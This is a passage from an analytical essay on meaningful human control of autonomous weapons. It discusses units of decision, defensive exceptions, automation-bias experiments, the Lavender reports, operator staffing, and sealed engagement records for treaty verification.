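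The time and place matter as much as the object. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) contrasts systems that apply force to a "what", meaning anything that fits a stored description, with systems whose commander has specified "where and when" force should occur. Gubrud's unit requires the person to decide the object, time and place. An order to destroy a truck at the farm at noon would not cover the same truck outside a school at three o'clock.

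A target can lose its status as a lawful target without changing its appearance. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that can be attacked lawfully while an army uses it to carry soldiers, but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A decision attached only to the bus would still appear to authorise the strike, whereas a decision to strike the bus while it was carrying soldiers would have lapsed.

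Gubrud did not say how long a decision remains valid. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) treated as an open question how far a person can be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it. Some delay is unavoidable, since even a bullet takes time to arrive. A sensible limit would probably depend on how quickly the situation can change. A delay of hours may be acceptable for a strike on a radar mast in a desert, while a few minutes may be too long for a strike on a truck in a town.

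The words "each single use" could also mean each shot. This makes no difference in the example, because every drone strikes once, but that reading would be absurd for guns. A soldier fires a burst with one pull of the trigger, and a ship's defensive gun fires thousands of rounds a minute, so no one decides on each round. A better unit is the engagement, which the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes as a sequence of actions ending with an attack on the intended target. Several shots at one tank can belong to one engagement.

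Two shots at the same tank do not always belong to the same decision, however. If the first shot stops the tank and its crew climb out with their hands up, a second shot would hit people who are surrendering. Gubrud's unit works reasonably well here, because the original decision concerned the tank as it was before the crew surrendered. Counting by target, and requiring a new decision when circumstances change materially, fits his words better than counting missions or bullets.

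### Weapons already in service

Every existing weapon passes if the unit is the mission. With smaller units, several would break the norm.

A landmine doesn't meet the requirement for a human decision if one use of force means an attack on a specific group or anything smaller. Someone decides where to lay the mine, but nobody decides who will set it off, perhaps years later. Gubrud and Altmann would let a treaty exclude mines as merely automatic devices, and Gubrud later suggested leaving them out because other treaties already deal with them. Both are reasons to limit a treaty's scope, but neither shows that a person decided on the explosion.

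Homing missiles differ in when they find their target. A heat-seeking missile that locks onto an aircraft the pilot has picked out meets even the single-target unit. Many others are launched before their sensors can detect the target and have to find it in flight. Gubrud called these "operationally autonomous", and his main example was the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. A video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed it avoiding unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking one ship out of several, all without human contact. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. If officers have identified the fleet, the missile meets the group unit under the chair's reading, but it fails the single-target unit if it chooses the ship itself.

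Gubrud went further and argued that a missile makes a decision even when officers have named the ship. It compares radar and infrared signals with a database and attacks when the match is good enough. The match is never certain, so the missile may mistake a cruise liner for a cruiser. This danger is real, but it is mostly one of error. A person still chose the target, much as a bomber crew chooses a bridge and may hit a house. Gubrud's argument is stronger when the missile searches for longer and over a wider area, because what it hits then depends more on the matching and less on the officer's choice.

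Radar-seeking loitering munitions violate the norm most clearly. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy waits in the air for a signal that matches an enemy radar, then dives onto the source. People choose the area and the kind of radar, and the munition finds the particular one. The people are therefore choosing almost exactly what the chair said would not suffice, a category of targets. Gubrud wanted to forbid any autonomous weapon from seeking generic classes of target, whether defined by physical features, behaviour or status. The ICRC is more lenient and would confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as military radars. With suitable limits, an army could probably use the Harpy under the ICRC's rule, but it could not under Gubrud's.

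Guns that defend ships would also fail to meet the norm without special treatment. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without input from an operator during the engagement. Sari notes that more than twenty other states have adopted it. If the norm outlawed the Phalanx, their sailors would have to face missiles that they have no time to assess themselves.

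### The exception for point defence

Gubrud and Altmann's exception for defences against incoming projectiles would cover these guns, because they protect a crewed ship, operate under supervision, and are used when people would react too slowly. The system must also, as far as feasible, give the supervisor adequate information and as much time as possible to stop a mistaken engagement. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed checks on who gave each command would apply to these systems too.

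In 2015 Gubrud added limits on range and a ban on autonomous return fire. The ban would keep a defensive system from becoming an offensive one. A radar that tracks an incoming shell can often locate the gun that fired it. Under the exception, the system could destroy the shell on its own, but a human would have to decide whether to fire at the gun and its crew.

The exception in effect counts something close to a mission, rather than a single target, as one use of force. If 40 missiles approach a ship, the crew makes one decision, to switch the gun to automatic, and the gun then selects the 40 targets. This is tolerable because almost nothing that flies at a warship at the speed of a missile is a civilian object.

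The wording leaves some awkward cases. Phalanx can also shoot at aircraft, but a piloted aircraft is not an incoming projectile, so the gun could fire automatically at a missile but not at the plane that launched it. When piloted aircraft could be near, a crew would have to keep the gun out of automatic mode or restrict what it may engage. An uncrewed warship would get no exception because nobody is aboard. Radar may detect slow attack drones minutes before they arrive, which would usually leave time for a person to decide, but there might not be enough time if 40 arrived together.

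Gubrud and Altmann's exception covers a crewed tank and an occupied town, but perhaps not an unattended electricity substation whose loss would cut power to a hospital. Governments want a broader exception. In the August debate, Czechia asked that the GGE's description not automatically cover air and missile defences, or the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at vehicles. It mentioned the defence of civilians, armed forces and critical infrastructure.

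Who grants exceptions may matter as much as how they are worded. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only for weapons that states have designated in an international agreement. Under this rule, an army could not widen the exceptions by calling a new weapon defensive.

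### People as targets

Gubrud and Altmann's exception never covers force against people. A sentry gun that shoots at anyone approaching a base would violate the norm even if the base were under attack and the guards had no time to react.

The ICRC wants a similar ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, since a soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago may now be wounded or surrendering. The draft before the GGE in August 2026 contained no such ban. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December, calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

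Article 36 cites precedents for protecting people more strictly than objects: the prohibitions on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and the separate treatment of anti-personnel mines. It also argues that a ban on targeting people would not be enough, partly because weapons aimed at objects kill the people inside them. The 40 vehicles, for example, have crews. A drone that looks for the shape of a vehicle has no person in its target profile, so the ICRC's prohibition on targeting people would not cover it. Under the norm, someone would still have to decide whether to attack each vehicle, and could notice if one was carrying prisoners.

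### Police, non-lethal weapons and machines

Gubrud and Altmann's treaty clause covers any robotic weapon under a state's jurisdiction or control, including those of its police. They also wanted to assert a human right not to suffer violent force or coercion on a machine's decision. They noted that a treaty could draw on human rights law as well as the law of war.

The larger units make little sense in policing. Under human rights law, as the ICRC summarises it, officers may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Whether it is necessary depends on what a particular person is doing. Suppose a robot with pepper spray faces twelve people who refuse to leave a square. An officer who orders it to clear the square has identified the group exactly, which would satisfy the GGE chair's reading, but has not considered whether a frightened man at the back needs to be sprayed.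 In policing, even the single shot becomes a plausible unit, because someone who has received one electric shock may have stopped resisting, and an officer needs a new reason to give another.

The norm and the diplomatic text treat non-lethal weapons differently. When the CCW talks began in 2014, their chair assured Gubrud that calling the weapons "lethal" was not meant to approve robots that carry Tasers or pepper spray. The main sentence of a December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), mentioned death only in the word "lethal" in the weapons' name. The version that governments adopted in September 2026, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes, requires the system to be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". An armed drone still fits that description when someone uses it only to wound or to destroy equipment.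 A robot that carries only pepper spray appears not to fit, but the norm would cover it.

The norm also covers force against machines, so it would require 40 decisions even if the 40 vehicles had no crews. The exception for point defence would apply only if the vehicles' projectiles were threatening an inhabited place. Requiring that many decisions is hard to justify for a fight between robots in an empty desert, where the main worry is accidental war and one decision to engage the opposing group would prevent that nearly as well as 40. A separate decision on each machine becomes more valuable when people are close enough for wreckage or a stray shot to hit them.

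Gubrud and Altmann did not define violent force itself. Gubrud recalled a sense at the early talks that delegates should focus on physical force and avoid the debate on cyber weapons. Switzerland, quoted by Article 36, thought the talks should include weapons with non-physical effects, such as cyber operations. Software that automatically jams a drone over a city fires nothing, but it may make the drone fall on someone.

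## What makes the decision a human one

Requiring a human decision for each use of force does not guarantee that anyone considers each one. An officer who has to approve 40 strikes can press the same key 40 times without examining any of them. Article 36 gives the example of a person who simply presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target. That person is in the loop and formally meets the requirement every time.

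To make the decision rather than just press a key, a person needs information about the target, time to use it, authority to refuse, some understanding of the system giving the advice, and controls that make firing a deliberate act. Gubrud and Altmann wrote standards for the information, the authority to refuse and the controls, but they set no minimum time for an ordinary decision and said little about what an operator should know about the software.

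### Information that does not come from the machine

The 2013 standards forbid the commander to rely on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessed data, but most targeting software now in use supplies these. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Read strictly, the standards would bar an officer from approving a strike because a program has labelled a vehicle a rocket launcher, since that is relying on target recognition. They would also bar the officer from trusting a map on which software has merged radar, video and intercepted calls, since that is relying on preprocessed data.

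A milder reading is possible, because a commander can use a tool without relying on it. Suppose software flags a barn, and an analyst then watches the video and sees soldiers loading rockets. The video would support the attack even without the software's label. But a person who has no evidence besides the label is only passing on the software's output.

Even on this reading, the ban on preprocessed data goes too far, since hardly anyone in a modern army sees raw data. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, borrow a useful distinction between sensors that infer from their measurements that an object exists and what it is, and devices that extend the range of human senses. A thermal camera lets the operator see in the dark, whereas the word "tank" beside a bright patch is an inference. A standard that restricted only inferences would allow the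 camera but would still be demanding. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft known only as a radar track, but under this standard the operator of a robotic aircraft could not fire on the same track.

People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule telling crews to disregard machine assessments would make such mistakes more likely. It would be safer to let crews give full weight to software assessments that count against an attack, but never to let them attack on the basis of software alone. Gubrud and Altmann did not propose this, but it fits a norm that requires a human decision to use force and does not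 require one to refrain.

### Time and the authority to refuse

A fixed minimum time for each decision would suit neither quick cases nor slow ones. An operator who has watched a lone tank for an hour may need only a second to decide, while an officer who has just received a suspect's name may need an hour to read the file.

The danger is greatest when the person has another job to do. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who also supervises armed drones. If the drones' software quickly produces a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that the list includes a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. The article quotes an analyst who doubts that pilots in combat have time to manage such drones at all.

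Gubrud and Altmann's duty to hold fire works as a rule about time, although they did not present it as one. If the moment to strike arrives before the commander has enough information, the commander must let it pass.

Neither the commander nor the operator may use a system's technical limits as an excuse, and the operator has a duty to refuse an inadequate system. This could leave an operator who had little real power carrying the blame. The duty to refuse also does little good if superiors punish operators who refuse, or keep demanding more targets. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* repeats what one Israeli intelligence source told the Guardian: "We were constantly being pressured". The source said that people shouted at them to bring more targets.

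How often reviewers reject proposals is a rough sign of whether they are free to reject them. If a program is right nine times in ten, a careful reviewer with good evidence should reject about one proposal in ten. If an office approves every proposal for months, either its software is unusually accurate or the proposals are not getting a real review.

### Understanding the system

Under Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, a commander may not rely on a program's advice and so needs no explanation of it. Amoroso and Tamburrini let software suggest targets, so they have to consider what the person using the software knows about it. They want that person trained in how such systems fail, for instance when the surroundings change in ways that are hard to model or when an opponent's software interferes.

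They add two requirements for designers. *Interpretability* means that operators can see the data the system uses in terms that make sense to a person. *Explainability* means that the system can also give reasons for its suggestions in such terms. In 2019, they noted that deep neural networks, which produced the best results in image classification, mostly met neither requirement. They concluded that weapons that fail these requirements are incompatible with meaningful human control.

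An explanation helps most when the operator can check it. If a program reports that it recognised a launcher by its long tube, the operator can look for the tube. But a score calculated from hundreds of phone records gives the operator nothing to look for, however clearly the screen presents it.

### A deliberate act at the controls

In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a treaty could require the operator to take an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to start an engagement, and to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity about which one the operator means. They also proposed "handshaking", in which the system and the operator confirm the choice to each other.

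Suppose a screen shows two tanks and a bus. The operator moves a cursor to the left-hand tank and selects it. The console displays the selected object, and the operator confirms that it is the right one. The operator gives a separate command to fire only after this confirmation, so a slip of the hand at any one step does not launch anything.

The same concern led Gubrud and Altmann to suggest a ban on control by brain-computer interface, a device that reads commands from brain activity. They asked whether the "determination" that the Pentagon requires of an operator could be as little as a conscious decision. Someone with an ordinary trigger can think about firing without doing it, but with a brain interface, the difference between thinking about firing and actually firing might depend on how well the device reads the signal.

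Requiring an operator to perform separate acts protects well against accidents but poorly against habit, because confirming quickly becomes a reflex, as it does with computer warnings. Records of these acts can later help prove that the operator gave the command, but not that the operator thought about it.

### A graded alternative

Amoroso and Tamburrini make strong human control the default, with agreed exceptions. Their approach is based on five ways of dividing the work between person and machine, adapted from a scheme by Noel Sharkey.

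| Level | Who does what | Where it could be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people fixed during planning; places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it | Defence of places or vehicles with people in them |
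| 5 | Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand | Nowhere |

A person is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, so all three satisfy the bare requirement of a human decision. Gubrud and Altmann's condition on information is stricter, and only level 1 clearly meets it. Amoroso and Tamburrini fall in between, accepting suggestions from software as normal but treating mere approval as a lower grade of control that needs a special reason.

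Amoroso and Tamburrini accept approval in planned attacks because people have already chosen the target. The operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed to make the attack unlawful. In a desert or at sea, the person giving approval can still check whether anyone has surrendered or is wounded. A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, and they count this as a strong reason to return to levels 1 and 2.

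In practice, choosing a target is hard to distinguish from approving one. If a program offers five targets, ranks one far above the rest and displays it in red, the operator still formally makes the choice. Whether the operator really chooses depends on how people respond to such advice, which psychologists can test.

### Experiments with bad advice

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two simulations of drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had shown and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to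 fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

The first experiment tested 135 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 Americans online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Their decisions about the missile changed about as often. Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

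These numbers need careful interpretation because participants were unsure of their memory, with an average confidence of about 55%, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so deferring to it was not foolish in itself, even though the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so we cannot tell from their results whether participants would have deferred as readily to a person.

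*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) made that comparison in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either a human analyst or an algorithm. They were told that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing.

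People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Some of that advice matched their original answer, so they must have given way to contrary advice more than 23% of the time. A well-tested human analyst influenced them most, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the algorithm more readily than the human. People therefore defer to human advisers as well as to algorithms, and an army would not eliminate deference by replacing its software with junior analysts.

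Horowitz and Kahn also found that a little knowledge of AI can make people more trusting of it. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching answers after an algorithm's advice was 20% among people with the lowest scores, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the highest. Many participants had good reason to take advice, however, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing.

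The best evidence on military personnel comes from the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

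The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' performance, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later than the civilians, and were much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The statistical adjustment for skill reduces the concern about this difference in recognition but does not remove it. Cadets are also students, and few are likely to have approved a strike.

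Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that distrust of algorithms is much more common than excessive trust. This result deserves less weight because they counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. The cadet figure comes from 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with an algorithm, so it probably includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

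### What simulations leave out

No one in these experiments had been awake for 20 hours, had lost friends the week before, or had a superior asking why the list was so short. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to military procedures for detecting threats. Participants also worked alone, whereas a real strike usually involves several people, who may catch an error or may each assume that someone else has checked.

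The advice in the laboratory was also wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably reject a program that bad. Errors in real use would be rarer and therefore harder to stay alert for. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The experiments may underestimate the problem in this respect.

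The experiments also tested only one type of error, acting on wrong advice, so they don't measure how often people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The 8% and 67% figures are not estimates of the error rate in a real targeting office. The experiments do show that people with little evidence of their own will often give up a correct answer, even when the adviser has warned them that it can be wrong.

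### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers were in charge of both batteries. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the shootdowns as a tragic example of automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn give a fuller explanation. The Patriot's automated tracking failed, as did the system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in the automated aid set off a chain of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings allowed those failures to continue.

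That practice matters more than the operator's psychology. If an organisation treats the automatic setting as normal, teaching the crew about automation bias would not change that default. The crew would still need a special reason to depart from it, and would have very little time to find one.

The shootdowns also show a weakness in the exception for point defence, which depends on a system being able to tell missiles from piloted aircraft.

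### Lavender

In *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Dawn, the account came from six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

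Abraham later explained the method in an interview with +972 Magazine, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. The program rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army chose a threshold and treated anyone rated above it as a member. Fortune (2024) notes that before the war, the army had reserved such assassinations for senior operatives it had assessed thoroughly.

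The officers' description of the human check has drawn the most attention. One source, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and would spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence. One of the Guardian's sources, quoted by Arab News, said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

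The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

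Some of this conflict may be between rules and practice, since the army cited its directives and the officers described their work. Both could be accurate on that point, but they directly contradict each other about whether software identified the suspects. *RUSI's The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024), however, found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

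If the officers are right, the check was nearly worthless. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a male baker or teacher. Ynetnews reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after random sampling suggested it was 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

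Those approvals would satisfy a norm that required only a human command, but not the 2013 standards, because without the program's rating the officer would know only that the target was a man. If the army is right that analysts had independent evidence, compliance with the standards would depend on what that evidence was.

Lavender also differs from the experiments in that their participants were free to ignore the advice and often failed to, whereas the officers described a policy that excused them from checking. Better training for operators would not fix this kind of problem because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders.

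### How many operators it takes

The number of people needed to make real decisions follows from a short sum:

operators needed = targets per minute × minutes per decision

If the 40 vehicles in the earlier example come up for decision evenly over ten minutes, operators must decide on four targets a minute. If each decision takes one minute, the army needs at least four operators, all fully occupied.

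| Time for each decision | Minimum number of operators |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 |
| 1 minute | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 40 |

These are minimums because targets rarely arrive at even intervals. If all 40 appeared at once, the chance to strike lasted two minutes and each decision took one minute, each operator could decide on only two targets and the army would need 20 operators. Operators also need breaks. If each is to be busy only half the time, the army needs eight operators instead of four, and 24 to staff three shifts a day. If a separate commander must also examine every target, the total doubles.

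The requirement is no burden for an army with 40 drones and a pilot for each, because someone is already watching every screen. It becomes harder to meet when an army wants a few people to control many weapons, which is a main attraction of swarms.

A main attraction of decision-support software is that it lets fewer people do targeting work faster. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. If software proposes targets ten times faster, an army must find ten times as many people to decide, give each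 decision a tenth of the time, or leave most of the proposals unused. Adding people costs money and ignoring proposals wastes the software, so commanders will be tempted to spend less time on each decision.

Counting by group would reduce the load, since three formations would need only three decisions. Each decision would take longer because the officer would have to look over a whole column, but probably not 18 times as long as for a single vehicle.

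### Remedies, and the evidence for them

*Training* has some support from the West Point results, though these cannot separate its effect from those of selection, skill or three years of public exposure to AI. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI followed algorithms more than those with almost none, so a short introductory course might make operators more trusting. Training that includes practice with a system's actual failures seems more promising, but none of these experiments tested it.

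The evidence on *interface design* is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues compared a talking humanoid robot, a talking machine and a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. People reversed their answers in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of disagreements respectively, so removing the humanlike features made little difference. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people trusted a software agent least when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and the study suggests they may more readily accept a report that it has "marked" the target. The agent's role also differed between the two conditions, so the wording is only one possible explanation.

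*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, recommends that systems make their reasoning visible and avoid social cues that inflate expectations. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. This complicates Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement of explainability, because an explanation that merely sounds convincing could lead an operator to approve a bad target with more confidence.

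*Forced delay* makes people think before they see the machine's advice, or hides the advice until they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment, participants could study the final photograph for as long as they liked and committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion. Most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A delay gives people time to consult evidence, but this experiment gave them none.

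*Independent evidence* therefore looks like the most important remedy, though the direct support for it is modest. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who kept their answers had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who switched. In the nine-country survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that the best designs encourage people to check an algorithm's output themselves. For a strike, that could mean showing the officer the video or intercepted message before the program's verdict, and requiring the officer to record a reason for attacking that does not mention the verdict.

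Such a rule would slow the work. If an operator needs five minutes to find and read the evidence for each vehicle, the 40 vehicles need 20 operators. An army that assigns four has in effect decided that most of the targets will either be attacked without a check or not be attacked.

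## How one engagement is recorded and sealed

An officer may study a target for five minutes or not at all, and the strike looks the same from outside either way. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that states record each attack as it happens and seal the recording at once. An inspector who sees it months later could then tell whether anyone had altered it.

### Why the check comes after the attack

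Arms inspectors usually examine a weapon before anyone uses it. With drones this would mean searching the software, which, as noted earlier, armies are unlikely to allow. Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even clear, well-documented code can be hard to interpret. A state could also obscure or encrypt it. The hardware helps mainly when a weapon has neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator, since it is then presumably autonomous.

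Inspection results also go out of date quickly. Even if inspectors read the control program and found nothing wrong, the army could soon upload a modified version that attacks by itself (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that inspectors could check a drone in advance without reading all of its software. They could examine only the part that releases the weapon and a "checkpoint", a short program that every command to that part must pass through. If the checkpoint accepts orders to fire only from the operator's console, the rest of the drone's software cannot fire the weapon. If it also accepts orders from parts that the inspectors cannot examine, they have to assume that AI could be giving those orders.

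This would suit weapons designed for it from the start. Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of existing systems may be too interconnected to separate, and that openness makes a weapon easier to hack. To detect later changes, inspectors would keep a hash of the approved code. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. At the next visit, inspectors would hash the installed code and compare the two results. But an army could install different software between visits and restore the original before the inspectors returned. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that repeatedly hashes the code and broadcasts the result, but an army at war would probably refuse to fit one to its drones.

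Even a perfect checkpoint establishes only that the order to fire came from the console. If software at the console can issue that order, the drone passes inspection even when no person decided to fire. To find out who decided on a particular attack, an inspector needs evidence from that attack.

Altmann also rejects live monitoring of the battlefield, because it could hinder operations and give an enemy useful information. The remaining option is a recording that the state keeps to itself until the information no longer matters to the fighting.

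### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone with a missile is circling over the farm in the earlier example, where 12 military vehicles are parked, and its operator wants to destroy one truck. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, with a few details from Altmann's 2024 account, the attack would go like this:

1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key containing an identity code. They must keep control of these keys at all times, and the weapon does not work without them.
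2. The console records the video and other data it shows the operator. A camera films the console and the operator's hands on the controls, and a log stores each command the console receives.
3. The operator selects the truck at 14:03:20 and gives the command to fire at 14:03:26.
4. The system saves the data from just before the selection until just after the command to fire. This is the engagement record, and the state keeps it.
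5. A "glass box" at the console, a recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study, stores a hash of the record with the time 14:03:26. The hash and the time together form the use-of-force identifier.
6. The drone launches its missile at 14:03:27. A glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores the time, along with a hash of the drone's own data. The drone keeps that data until the state downloads it.
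7. The console sends its identifier over the ordinary radio link to the drone's glass box, which stores it too.
8. Inspectors from the treaty implementing organisation later download the contents of both glass boxes and keep them in a database.

If there is ever a question about the attack, the organisation asks the state for the engagement record, computes the record's hash and compares it with the hash in its database.

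The times must also be in the right order:

time of the command at the console < time of the shot at the weapon

In this example the command came one second before the launch. If the drone's glass box had recorded the launch at 14:03:24, the command could not have caused it.

This test depends on how closely the clocks agree. If each clock can be wrong by up to one second, the two can disagree by up to two seconds, so a recorded gap of one second does not show which event came first. Gubrud and Altmann did not say how accurate the clocks must be. Since a weapon may fire a fraction of a second after the command, the clocks would need to agree to within a small part of a second. Satellite time makes this technically easy, but it is harder where an enemy is jamming satellite signals.

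The identifier reaches the drone only after the drone has fired, so it can help to expose an unauthorised shot but cannot prevent one. A stricter design would prevent the weapon from firing until it received a sealed command that named the target. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) suggests a similar safeguard for AI programs that send emails. Before delivering a message, the mail server would check for a person's approval that names the recipient and the exact attachment. This design would protect better against weapon software that fires by itself, but it would add a part that could fail in combat.

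Naming the target matters even without such a lock. An identifier in the drone's glass box shows that somebody at the console gave a command, but not which truck they ordered it to hit. To establish that, an investigator would have to compare the console's video with the drone's own data, so both must contain the target's position or image.

### Weapons destroyed in the attack

The scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home. A loitering munition or a small attack drone blows itself up, along with any glass box on board. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station up to the moment of attack. The station would store the data and compute both hashes, one for the console's record and one for the weapon's.

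The 2024 variant keeps a record of the attack but loses much of the benefit of having two recorders. In the original scheme, one glass box sits on a separate machine and may detect the launch independently. In the variant, everything passes through the control station, so faulty or malicious software there could corrupt both records before anyone hashes them. If jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the weapon's data will also stop before the moment investigators most want to see.

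Both Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), and they need that many because their losses are so high. The variant would therefore be the normal procedure for much of today's drone warfare. Kallenborn notes that investigators can sometimes recover flight logs and video from downed drones, which would give them evidence that had not passed through the control station. But advanced military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Altmann says the rules for weapons destroyed in the attack still have to be worked out.

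### How a hash seals a file

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version become one such code.

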